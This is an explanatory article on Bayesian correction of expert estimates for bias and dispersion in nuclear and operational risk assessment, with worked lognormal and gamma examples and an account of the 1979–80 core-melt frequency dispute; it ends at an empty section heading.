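# Bayesian models of expert bias, calibrated against observed outcomes

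## Expert estimates as data with error

Bayesian models of expert bias correct the estimates that experts give when data are too scarce to measure a quantity directly. The analyst, who forms the final distribution from the experts' estimates, treats each estimate as a measurement that contains error. Estimates can be consistently too high or too low, and their errors can also vary randomly from case to case. If the true values for earlier estimates are now known, the analyst can use them to estimate the size of both kinds of error and correct new estimates accordingly. Decision analysts and nuclear engineers developed this approach from the 1970s onward. It is needed in any risk model whose events have rarely or never happened, and models of the risks from advanced AI consist largely of such events.

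### Where a risk model needs experts

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate the risk of an accident from the probabilities or rates of the events that make it up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first developed PRAs of nuclear plants in the 1970s, and its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the steps. Analysts name the outcome to prevent, which for a reactor is usually damage to the fuel in the core. They list the initiating events that could cause it, such as a break in a pipe carrying cooling water, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they identify the combinations of later failures that lead from each initiating event to the outcome, multiply that event's frequency by the probability of each combination, and add up the results.

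An event tree diagrams those combinations. It starts from one initiating event and branches according to whether each plant system succeeds or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or core damage (NRC glossary, *Event tree*). In this very small example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in a thousand reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

| Emergency pump | Operators connect a backup supply | End state | Frequency per reactor-year |
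|---|---|---|---|
| starts (0.99) | not needed | recovery | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| fails (0.01) | in time (0.9) | recovery | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| fails (0.01) | too late (0.1) | core damage | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The tree has three nodes. A node is any event or quantity whose probability or value somebody must supply, often conditional on what came before. The pump's failure probability is the easiest to estimate, because the plant tests the pump regularly and can count failures. Large pipe breaks are rare enough that the count may be zero or one. Perhaps nobody has ever watched a crew connect a backup supply after a real pipe break and pump failure, so the 0.1 probability that the crew is too late has to come from somebody's judgment. If the crew would be too late half the time, core damage is five times as frequent as the table shows, however good the pump data are.

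Real assessments have relied on judgment far more than this toy example suggests. In *Expert opinion*, a chapter of their risk analysis textbook, Bedford and Cooke (2001) write that subjective probabilities have been a dominant source of failure probabilities since the field began. Two widely used sources, the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) and a 1977 reliability standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, rest on unstructured surveys of expert opinion. Several later databases and safety studies took most of their figures from those two. An expert's error from the mid-1970s could therefore reappear in later assessments whose readers took it for data.

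### Bayes' theorem and the analyst's model of the expert

Call the unknown quantity u and the expert's estimate of it u′. Before hearing from the expert, the analyst holds a prior distribution p(u), which may be very wide. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution that the analyst should hold afterwards:

p(u | u′) = L(u′ | u) p(u) / ∫ L(u′ | v) p(v) dv

The denominator only makes the result add up to one. The likelihood, L(u′ | u), contains everything the analyst believes about the expert. It is the probability that the expert would state u′ if the true value were u. Newcomers tend to reverse the condition and read it as the probability that the expert is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Use of Experts & Bayes' Theorem* describe it as the observer's judgment of the probability that the expert will give this particular evidence when a given state of the world is true. The analyst has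 to build this model of the expert's credibility.

Suppose the analyst thinks the operators' failure probability is either 0.1 or 0.5, with even odds, and the expert states 0.1. The analyst might judge that a sharp expert would state 0.1 with probability 0.9 if that were the true value and with probability 0.1 if the true value were 0.5. The posterior probability of the lower value is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. An optimist would also state 0.1 with probability 0.9 when it is true, but with probability 0.6 when the true value is 0.5. The same estimate from him gives the lower value a posterior probability of only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Averaged over the two possible values, the operators' failure probability is 0.14 with the sharp expert and 0.26 with the optimist, and the frequency of core damage in the tree nearly doubles with it.

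The posterior equals the prior if the expert would give the same answer whatever the truth, and it puts all its probability on a single value if the expert never errs.

### Bias and dispersion

For quantities that range over several powers of ten, such as failure rates, the natural measure of error is the ratio E of the estimate to the true value. For example, E = 0.25 means that the expert underestimated by a factor of four. The bias b is the mean of ln E, and the dispersion σ is the standard deviation of ln E.

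Consider two experts with four past estimates each, all of which measurement has since settled. Expert A's error ratios were 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.31. Expert B's were 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. Taking logarithms gives A a bias of −1.39, a factor of four too low, and a dispersion of only 0.18. B has a bias of zero and a dispersion of 1.96. (Averaging B's raw ratios instead would give 3.15 and make B look like someone who estimates three times too high, which is one reason for working in logarithms.)

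A's estimates are much more useful than B's, even though A was wrong every time and B was within a factor of two half the time. If the pattern holds, the truth should lie within about 35% of four times A's next estimate nine times in ten. No multiplier improves B's estimates, so the best the analyst can do is put a wide distribution around the stated figure, from one twenty-fifth of it to twenty-five times it. Four cases are too few to put much trust in these numbers for either expert.

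The distinction between bias and dispersion matters more when a model multiplies nodes together, because the logarithms of the errors add. If each of the three nodes in the tree is a factor of two too low, the answer is eight times too low. If each node has no bias and a dispersion of 0.69 (also a factor of two), and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. Slight optimism in every estimate is therefore more dangerous in a long chain than independent noise.

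### The lognormal distribution

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution. Risk analysts use the lognormal for rates and error ratios because its values are never negative and because, on a log scale, ten times too high and ten times too low are errors of the same size. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the quantity has median e^μ, mean e^(μ + σ²/2), and 95th percentile e^(μ + 1.645σ).

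Practitioners usually state the spread as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median, which equals e^(1.645σ). A failure rate with a median of 10⁻⁴ per year and an error factor of 10 has a σ of 1.40 and a 90% interval from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

The mean of a lognormal distribution lies above its median because of the long upper tail. At an error factor of 3 the mean is 1.25 times the median; at 10 it is 2.7 times, and at 30 it is 8.5 times. An analyst therefore has to know which of the two an expert meant. If the analyst mistakes a median for a mean, then at an error factor of 10 the expert will appear to be biased by almost a factor of three, even without having made any mistake about the plant. The lognormal also fits badly near the top of the probability scale, since it puts some weight on values above 1. This matters little for a failure with a probability of one in ten thousand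 but a lot for an event with a probability near one half, so event probabilities of ordinary size need a different scale.

Many experts give an interval or a full distribution, which lets the analyst check calibration, meaning whether stated probabilities and intervals agree with how often the events or values occur. A calibrated expert's 90% intervals should contain the true value nine times in ten. Expert B could achieve this by stating error factors of 25. If Expert A reported only how tightly his estimates cluster, he would state an error factor of about 1.3 around a number four times too low, and his intervals would nearly always miss the true value. Calibration varies a great deal between professions. Shirazi (2009), in *Data-Informed Calibration and Aggregation of Expert Judgment in a Bayesian Framework*, cites work that found weather forecasters well calibrated on rain and daily temperatures,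 and other work that found financial analysts significantly overestimated the growth of corporate earnings.

### Morris's proposal, and simply believing the expert

Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) proposed ways of merging several experts' probability distributions into one, which then served as an input to a Bayesian analysis. Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) instead treated the expert's opinion as data. The decision maker first encodes what he knows about the expert, then uses Bayesian inference to incorporate the expert's opinion into his own. Shirazi credits Morris with the first formal proposal to apply Bayesian methods to expert judgment.

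Morris followed it in 1977 with *Combining Expert Judgments*, which contains a simple result for a single expert and a continuous quantity. If the expert is calibrated and states a density g(u), the decision maker should multiply it by his own prior, p(u), and normalize the product to get his posterior. The paper also offers a method for calibrating an expert subjectively when the decision maker has no past cases.

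Oddly, this rule can combine two widely differing estimates into one with a narrower spread than either. If the analyst's median for some rate is 10⁻³ and the expert's is 10⁻⁵, each with an error factor of 10, the product has a median of 10⁻⁴ and an error factor of about 5. The narrower spread is correct if the two people reasoned from separate evidence and each stated their uncertainty honestly. If they had read the same reports, the multiplication counts those reports twice.

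Morris later derived a multiplicative rule from axioms, hoping to spare the decision maker from assessing a complicated likelihood. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, a reply in the same journal, objected that the rule does not allow for dependence between the decision maker's assessment and the expert's, and that calibrating the expert properly requires the same work the rule was meant to avoid. The objection seems right, and it explains why later work focused on the likelihood.

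The alternative is to adopt the expert's distribution as one's own. The statistician DeGroot, whom Shirazi quotes, described a range of meanings of "expert", from someone whose distribution the analyst would adopt to any person or system that will offer a prediction. Under Morris's rule, the posterior equals g(u) only if the analyst's prior is flat and the expert is calibrated. An analyst who copies the expert's distribution into a node is therefore making a strong claim about the expert, usually without checking any past estimates. If the analyst copies expert A's next distribution, the node will be too low by a factor of four, and its narrow interval will make the estimate look well established.

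Morris's approach assumes that the expert is an honest source of data. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, observes that Bayesian decision theorists make this assumption, while game theorists study experts who have a stake in what the listener does. In the game theorists' standard model, an expert whose interests conflict with the listener's never reveals everything he knows. An error model can correct for a constant bias, whatever its cause. It works less well if the expert learns how the analyst adjusts his figures and changes them to compensate, for example by dividing them by four because the analyst multiplies them by four.

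### Two ways to learn from outcomes

Suppose an expert estimates that a certain valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking per use. The plant then operates the valve 2,000 times and it sticks eight times. Those failures are direct evidence about u, the valve's true chance of sticking, and suggest that it is 4 in 1,000. Now suppose instead that nobody has tested this valve, but the same expert once estimated twenty other components, and tests later showed his figures to be about four times too low. Those results affect the estimate for this valve only by changing the analyst's model of the expert, but they also raise it to about 4 in 1,000.

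Both kinds of evidence fit into one formula. Let D stand for the component's own history and R for the record, the set of past estimates paired with their outcomes:

p(u | u′, D, R) ∝ p(u) · P(D | u) · L_R(u′ | u)

where L_R is the likelihood with the bias and dispersion that the analyst has learned from R. The multiplication assumes that the expert had not already seen D, since otherwise the valve's failures would count twice. As D grows it swamps everything else and the expert ceases to matter. A growing record never has that effect, because even perfect knowledge of b leaves the case-by-case scatter σ, along with some doubt about whether twenty pumps and switches are a fair guide to a valve.

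For rare events, though, D contains few or no occurrences. If core melts occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 400 reactor-years is 96%. At ten times that rate it is still 67%, so 400 reactor-years without a core melt barely help distinguish the two rates. A record of how similar estimates compared with observed outcomes may distinguish them better, and it is available before the first accident.

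The letters pages of *Nuclear Science and Engineering* carried an argument over whether an expert's estimate can be used as data. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) built a distribution for the frequency of core melt from operating experience, including near misses, then updated it with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, which they treated as an expert's opinion. Harry Martz of the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory objected in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method* that this was a misapplication, because opinion normally supplies the prior and observations update it. Easterling made the same objection in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1980). Apostolakis and Mosleh answered in their *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"* that new evidence need not be statistical and that for rare events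 it will almost always consist of experts' opinions. In response to Easterling, they added that the prior and the likelihood are both subjective distributions.

The order of factors does not change a product, so the critics' complaint about reversed roles has little mathematical force. But the choice of roles affects whether the calculation allows for bias in the study. Lewis (1984), in *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, took the conventional route, using an approximation to the Reactor Safety Study's result as the prior and the absence of any core melt as the one observation. The mean probability fell by a factor of 2 to 4, presumably because the accident-free years trimmed the long upper tail, on which the mean of a lognormal-like distribution depends. This approach uses the study's own center and spread for the prior, with no term for the possibility that such studies tend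 to give low estimates. Apostolakis and Mosleh's arrangement has that term, and they went on to write it out for lognormal errors.

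## The lognormal error model for failure rates

In 1986 Mosleh and Apostolakis built on Morris's approach and proposed two ways to write the analyst's likelihood, both of which Shirazi describes. In the multiplicative model the expert's estimate is the true value times an error, and in the additive model it is the true value plus an error. The multiplicative model is nearly always the appropriate one for failure rates.

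### From the error ratio to a corrected estimate

Write the estimate as u′ = u·E, and suppose that the error ratio E is lognormal with bias b (and so a median of e^b) and dispersion σ. Taking logarithms gives

ln u′ = ln u + b + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

For a given true value u, the logarithm of the estimate is therefore normal around ln u + b, and the likelihood is

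L(u′ | u) = 1/(u′σ√(2π)) · exp[−(ln u′ − ln u − b)² / (2σ²)]

The u′ in front comes from changing variables from E to u′. It does not depend on u, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem. The likelihood, as a function of u, peaks at u′/e^b, the estimate divided by the expert's median error ratio.

Now let the analyst's prior be lognormal with median m₀ and log standard deviation σ₀. The exponents of the prior and the likelihood are both quadratic in ln u, so their product is another lognormal, with median m and log standard deviation s:

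1/s² = 1/σ₀² + 1/σ²

ln m = w(ln u′ − b) + (1 − w) ln m₀, where w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²)

Precision is the reciprocal of variance. On the log scale, the posterior precision is the sum of the precisions of the corrected estimate and the prior, and the posterior median is the average of the corrected estimate and the prior median, each weighted by its precision.

Suppose an expert puts the chance that a new type of relief valve fails to open at 1 × 10⁻⁴ per demand (a demand is one occasion when the valve has to open). His estimates for earlier components, whose failure rates were later established by testing, had a median error ratio of 0.5 and a dispersion of 0.9. This example treats both figures as known, although in practice the analyst has to estimate them from the record. The analyst's prior, based on valves in general, has a median of 1 × 10⁻³ and a log standard deviation of 1.5, so its 90%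 interval runs from 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻².

Dividing the expert's estimate by 0.5 corrects it to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Its precision is 1/0.81 = 1.23 and the prior's is 1/2.25 = 0.44, so the corrected estimate gets 74% of the weight. The weighted average of the logs is 0.735 × (−8.52) + 0.265 × (−6.91) = −8.09, which gives a posterior median of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. The posterior log standard deviation is 0.77, and the 90% interval runs from 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻³. The posterior median is about three times the expert's figure, with a factor of 2 from the bias correction and a factor of about 1.5 from the prior.

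The table shows how the answer depends on what the analyst assumes.

| Assumption | Weight on the estimate | Posterior median | 90% interval | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error ratio 0.5, σ = 0.9 | 0.74 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bias ignored, σ = 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Median error ratio 0.5, σ doubled to 1.8 | 0.41 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
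| As in the first row, but with no prior information | 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Ignoring the bias lowers the median by 40%; without the prior, the median would fall by half. Doubling the dispersion raises the median because the analyst gives a less reliable expert's estimate less weight relative to the prior, which is higher. It also triples the upper end of the interval and raises the mean by a factor of 2.4. PRAs often carry the mean forward, so for this valve a wrong σ would cause a larger error than ignoring the bias.

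The width of the posterior depends only on σ and σ₀, so the analyst becomes equally confident whether the estimate agrees with the prior or contradicts it. If the expert had given an estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁸, the posterior would have had the same error factor of 3.6, around a median with little support from either the expert or the prior. An analyst who sees a conflict that large should check whether the expert's estimate and the prior refer to the same failure.

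### When errors add

The additive model is u′ = u + b + e, with b and the noise e measured in the same units as the quantity. With a normal prior, the posterior mean is again a precision-weighted average, this time without logarithms. The additive model fits quantities whose errors are about the same size whatever the true value, and quantities that can be negative or have an arbitrary zero, such as temperatures and calendar dates.

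A normal error model works badly for the valve. A normal distribution centered on 1 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard deviation of 1 × 10⁻⁴ gives a 16% probability that the failure rate is below zero. For a component that fails once in a hundred demands, the same standard deviation would mean that the expert's estimates were nearly always within 2% of the true rate, and no expert is that accurate.

Ratios work poorly for temperatures because they depend on the scale used. Shirazi considers a forecaster who predicts 78°F on a day that reaches 85°F. The ratio of forecast to outcome is 0.92 in Fahrenheit and 0.87 in Celsius (he gives roughly these figures the other way round). He accepts the discrepancy as variation whose effect fades in a large enough data set. The additive model would handle temperatures better, because the forecast is 7 Fahrenheit degrees too low, which is the same error as 3.9 Celsius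 degrees.

An analyst who is unsure which model fits can usually tell by sorting past cases by outcome and looking at the raw errors. If these grow roughly in proportion to the outcome, the errors are multiplicative. The choice of model hardly matters when errors are small compared with the quantity, as when a repair estimated at 20 hours takes 21.

### What the geometric mean assumes

With several experts whose errors are independent, each one adds a term to the average:

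ln m = [ln m₀/σ₀² + Σ(ln uᵢ′ − bᵢ)/σᵢ²] / [1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σᵢ²]

If every bias is zero, every σᵢ equals the same σ, and σ₀ grows without limit so that the prior carries no weight, the formula reduces to the plain average of the logs. Then m is the geometric mean of the n experts' estimates, with a log standard deviation of σ/√n. Analysts who take a geometric mean are therefore assuming that the experts are unbiased, equally precise and independent, and that they knew nothing beforehand themselves, though they often choose it because it seems to avoid assumptions.

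The first assumption can do a lot of harm. Suppose twelve experts, each with a dispersion of 0.9, give estimates for the valve whose geometric mean is 1 × 10⁻⁴. The formula gives a 90% interval from 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. If all twelve have the same median error ratio of 0.5, the corrected value is 2 × 10⁻⁴, outside the interval. Adding experts narrows the interval around the wrong number. (Experts whose errors are correlated from case to case cause further trouble, since σ/√n then overstates what each new one contributes.)

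A noninformative prior must also be flat on the log scale, so that every tenfold range gets equal weight. A prior flat in u itself gives the range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² ten times the weight of the range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. For a single expert, using the flat prior in u instead multiplies the posterior median by e^(σ²), which raises the valve's median from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴.

### Experts who give percentiles

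Suppose the valve expert states a 5th percentile of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, a median of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and a 95th percentile of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal are 3.29 standard deviations apart on the log scale, so his stated spread is ln(9)/3.29 = 0.67. If the median were far from midway between the other two on that scale, no lognormal would fit all three, and the analyst would do well to ask the expert to explain his percentiles before choosing another distribution.

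The stated spread is the expert's opinion of his own accuracy, whereas his record gives a dispersion of 0.9. The simplest treatment is to take his median as u′ and use 0.9, which gives the same result as the first row of the table. Using the 0.67 from his stated spread would instead give a posterior median of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and a 90% interval from 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.1 × 10⁻⁴. This would lower the upper end by about a third, based only on the expert's confidence.

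Still, the expert's intervals are useful if he gives wider ones for components he knows less well. The analyst can instead divide each of the expert's past log errors by the spread stated for that case. If the results have a standard deviation of 1.35, the expert's intervals have been too narrow by that factor, and the analyst multiplies the next stated spread by 1.35. The valve's spread of 0.67 becomes 0.90. If the expert gives an unfamiliar component an error factor of 10, which corresponds to a spread of 1.40, the adjusted spread is 1.89.

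Either way, the expert's answer enters the likelihood once, because the three percentiles describe a single judgment. An analyst who treated them as three estimates would count the same opinion three times.

Other experts find percentiles unnatural. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) reviews how banks model losses from fraud, system failures and similar causes. Shevchenko and Peters cite work suggesting that bank staff understand questions about how often a loss above some amount will occur. An expert might also give a mean and a range, for example 0.5 losses a year with a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. Shevchenko and Peters solve numerically for the gamma distribution that matches both the mean and the range.

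### The gamma alternative

The gamma distribution is a common choice for rates because it allows only positive values, like the lognormal, and combines easily with counts of events. In one model that Shevchenko and Peters describe, a bank's annual number of losses follows a Poisson distribution with unknown rate λ. The prior for λ, based on industry data, is a gamma distribution with shape α and scale β. Each expert's estimate δ has a gamma distribution with mean λ and standard deviation λ/√ξ, so a larger ξ means a more precise expert. The ratio δ/λ has the same gamma distribution whatever the true rate, so this is also a multiplicative error model, but with gamma instead of lognormal errors.

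After M experts with average estimate δ̄, and N losses in T years, the posterior is proportional to

λ^(α − 1 − Mξ + N) · exp[−λ(T + 1/β) − Mξδ̄/λ]

This is a generalized inverse Gaussian distribution. A new year of data changes only N and T, so updating is easy, although computing the mean requires Bessel functions.

Their numerical example uses the prior just described, with a mean of 0.5 losses a year, and an expert who says 0.7 with ξ = 4. The true rate is 0.6. The bank has no losses in the first four years, so an estimate from its own counts alone stays at zero for those years. The estimate that includes the expert stays closer to 0.6 than the alternatives, especially in the early years. This is only one simulated history, and the expert was only 17% too high. Shevchenko and Peters report that the method also did better on the same data with less accurate experts, as long as the bank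 had few years of loss data.

The model assumes that experts are unbiased, since the mean of δ is λ. Shevchenko and Peters comment that perhaps only the regulator, who sees the whole market, could recognize a bias. An analyst with a record of an expert's past errors could remove the bias by dividing δ by the expert's average error ratio before using the formula. Shevchenko and Peters' estimate of ξ is harder to defend. It is the squared mean of the experts' estimates divided by their variance, so it measures how closely the experts agree. If all of a bank's experts underestimate by half, they may still agree closely, and the model will treat them as very precise. Shevchenko and Peters' lognormal model for the size of losses has the same weakness, because it uses the precision-weighted average derived above with every b set to zero and takes the experts' σ from their disagreement.

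One attraction of the gamma version for safety work is that a low estimate does less to rule out a very high failure rate. As λ rises far above the stated estimate, the gamma likelihood falls only as a power of λ, much more slowly than the lognormal likelihood.

### The Reactor Safety Study as one expert

Apostolakis and Mosleh's 1979 core-melt paper came before the lognormal model and used a gamma function as its likelihood, but the reasoning was the same. The Reactor Safety Study's most likely value for the core-melt frequency was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. After considering the study's critics, Apostolakis and Mosleh judged that this value was most probably too low by a factor of ten, an error ratio of 0.1. Their likelihood therefore peaked at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, with 95% of its area below 7.1 × 10⁻⁴. It was proportional to λ·exp(−6667λ), the same likelihood an analyst would get from observing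 one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years.

The prior was based on 310 US reactor-years of operating experience without a melt. Apostolakis and Mosleh counted one near miss, the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, as 0.03 of a melt. They chose a gamma prior with a shape of 0.12 and a rate of 120 reactor-years, which has a mean of 10⁻³ and a 99th percentile of 1.5 × 10⁻². Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gave a gamma posterior with a shape of 1.12 and a rate of 6,787.

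| Core melts per reactor-year | 5th percentile | Mode | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Apostolakis and Mosleh's prior | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | none | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Their likelihood, scaled to a distribution | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
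| Their posterior | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Martz's corrected posterior | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Besides complaining about reversed roles, Martz repeated the calculation in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method*. He first fitted a prior to the study's own percentiles, without the critics' factor of ten, and updated it with 310 melt-free years. The median fell only from 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. He then used the critics' version as the prior and got a median of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, very close to the original paper's. He concluded that the original paper's prior was so diffuse that the Bayesian analysis had hardly any benefit.

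That agreement was a coincidence caused by a mathematical error. Martz had split the likelihood into two factors whose product did not equal the original, which added 6,000 melt-free reactor-years that nobody had observed. Apostolakis and Mosleh pointed this out in their reply, and Martz published new figures in a *Corrigendum*, with a median double theirs.

Easterling's *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* explained the difference. A gamma distribution with shape α and rate β has the same form as the likelihood from α − 1 melts in β reactor-years. The likelihood was therefore equivalent to one melt in 6,667 years, and the prior to −0.88 melts in 120 years. Together they gave 0.12 melts in 6,787 years, or a mode of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, close to the study's own figure. The actual experience of 0.03 melts in 310 years should have changed the mode only from 1.50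 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.48 × 10⁻⁴. The point had some political importance because Norman Rasmussen, who directed the Reactor Safety Study, had cited the Bayesian analysis to a congressional subcommittee in February 1979 as support for the study's results.

In their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1980) conceded that the prior gave more weight to very small frequencies than their knowledge could justify. Its 5th percentile corresponds to one melt in more than 13 trillion reactor-years. They regretted not presenting several posteriors side by side, and wrote that checking the final mode against their earlier judgment would have exposed the problem. They maintained that the other differences were not very significant for a risk analysis, and noted that Rasmussen had quoted only their 95th percentile, which was close to the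 critics'.

Easterling was right about the prior, but his comparison overstates the damage. The mode fell by a factor of eight, while the median fell by a factor of two. The mode of such a skewed distribution depends heavily on the scale, and the same posterior plotted against ln λ peaks at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Easterling's counting rule gives negative melts because it takes a prior flat in λ as its zero point. Measured from a prior flat on the log scale, the 1979 prior is worth 0.12 melts in 120 years, so it added almost no information. With a completely flat log-scale prior, the likelihood gives a median of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, near Apostolakis and Mosleh's 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. With a prior flat in λ, it gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, near Martz's 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Most of the disagreement over the numbers was about what an analyst with no opinion should believe. A lognormal prior with a stated median and spread, like the one for the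 valve, at least commits the analyst to an opinion that others can inspect.

Apostolakis and Mosleh had the better examples in the dispute over whether data are more objective than opinion. Their reply to Martz cited the record of failures to scram (to shut a reactor down in an emergency). The NRC counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while one of several interpretations of the same operating experience by the Electric Power Research Institute was no failures in 114,332 tests. They also asked how their critics would turn the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island into an objective likelihood. Counting it as one full core melt would raise their posterior mean from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁴.

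Even the Poisson likelihood that Martz preferred assumes a constant melt rate, though plants differ and licensing rules change. Apostolakis repeated this argument in later conference slides, denying that the Three Mile Island reactor is exchangeable with current ones and concluding that pooled accident counts should not be used to derive today's core-damage frequencies. *Core-Melt Probability Update* (Lewis, 1988) updated the estimate for US reactors continuously as melt-free years accumulated. It defined a melt as "core on the floor", which excludes Three Mile Island because the molten fuel there stayed inside the reactor vessel.

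The letters barely addressed the factor of ten, although it affected the answer more than the prior did. With the same prior and the same shape of likelihood, a factor of 3 would have given a posterior mean of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a factor of 30 about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Easterling thought the likelihood optimistic but accepted it as a personal assessment, and Martz warned that interpreting the critics differently would probably change the results significantly. Apostolakis and Mosleh had based the factor on a debate about the study, not on earlier risk estimates whose outcomes were known.

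## Assembling a record of estimates and outcomes

A correction like Apostolakis and Mosleh's factor of ten can come from past cases instead of debate if someone recorded both the estimates and the outcomes. Collecting these pairs carelessly can make an unbiased expert appear biased by a factor of two.

### What makes a usable pair

The expert has to write down the estimate before anyone knows the outcome, because people tend to remember their predictions as closer to the truth than they were. The expert should also note whether the figure is a mean or a median, and whether it applies per demand, per hour or per year.

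The expert and the analyst also need the same definition of the quantity. They should agree in advance, for example, on whether a relief valve that opens halfway has failed to open. They should also agree on who will judge the outcome, from which source and on what date. In the core-melt dispute, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute arrived at different counts of failures to scram. An expert who put the chance of such a failure at 1 in 10,000 would have been about 20% too low by the NRC's count and far too high by the Institute's.

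Here is an invented record for one expert, as it stood at the end of 2025.

| Quantity | Year of estimate | Estimate | Evidence so far | Outcome | E | ln E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pump fails to start, per demand | 2016 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 40 failures in 8,000 demands | 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Circuit breaker fails to open, per demand | 2016 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 25 failures in 50,000 demands | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 | 0.69 |
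| Median hours to replace a pump seal | 2017 | 10 | 60 repairs | 16 | 0.63 | −0.47 |
| Diesel generator fails to start, per demand | 2018 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 3 failures in 150 demands | 2 × 10⁻² | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Check valve fails to close, per demand | 2018 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | no failures in 2,000 demands | unclear | undefined | undefined |
| Years until the new backup batteries need replacing | 2019 | 8 | still in service after 6 years | more than 6 | below 1.33 | below 0.29 |

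Only the first three rows are straightforward, and even there the analyst has to track the direction of each error. An optimist underestimates failure rates and repair times but overestimates lifetimes. If the record mixes lifetimes with the other two, his errors partly cancel and he looks unbiased. Entering each lifetime as its reciprocal, a rate, avoids this.

### Noisy counts and zero failures

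The diesel generator's outcome is itself an estimate. Three failures in 150 demands could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 0.5% and 5%, so the expert may have been almost right or ten times too low. With k failures, the log of the observed rate has a sampling variance of roughly 1/k, which adds to the expert's own scatter:

Var(observed ln E) ≈ σ² + 1/k

An analyst who leaves out the second term attributes the test's random error to the expert. If the expert's dispersion is 0.9 and each outcome is estimated from three failures, the dispersion will appear to be 1.07. With 40 failures per outcome, it will appear to be 0.91, and the correction hardly matters.

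The approximation is poor for very small counts and useless for the check valve, which had no failures, because 1/k is infinite and ln E would need the logarithm of zero. Some analysts add half a failure, but the result then depends mostly on the number of tests. This adjustment makes the valve's rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the expert's estimate 20% too high. If the plant had tested the valve only 200 times, the same adjustment would make his estimate too low by a factor of eight.

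Dropping the row is worse, because zeros are most common where the true rate is low. Suppose an expert correctly estimates the failure rate of many valves, each with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and each tested 2,000 times. About 55% of the valves will show no failures. The rest will show at least one, so their observed rates will be at least 5 × 10⁻⁴. The average ln E over those rows is −0.72, which makes the expert's correct estimates look too low by a factor of about two.

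The better remedy is to stop computing ln E for such rows and use the count directly. If the component fails k times in n demands, and the prior for the true rate is flat on the log scale, the probability of the count given the expert's estimate is

P(k | u′, b, σ) = ∫ Poisson(k; n·u′·e^(−b−ε)) · N(ε; 0, σ²) dε

where N is the normal density of the expert's case-by-case error ε. The formula works for any count, including zero, and gives each row the weight it deserves. For the check valve, the chance of no failures is 55% if the expert was right, 30% if the true rate is twice his estimate and 0.25% if it is ten times as high. The row is therefore good evidence against a gross underestimate and says little about anything else.

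### Outcomes that have not arrived

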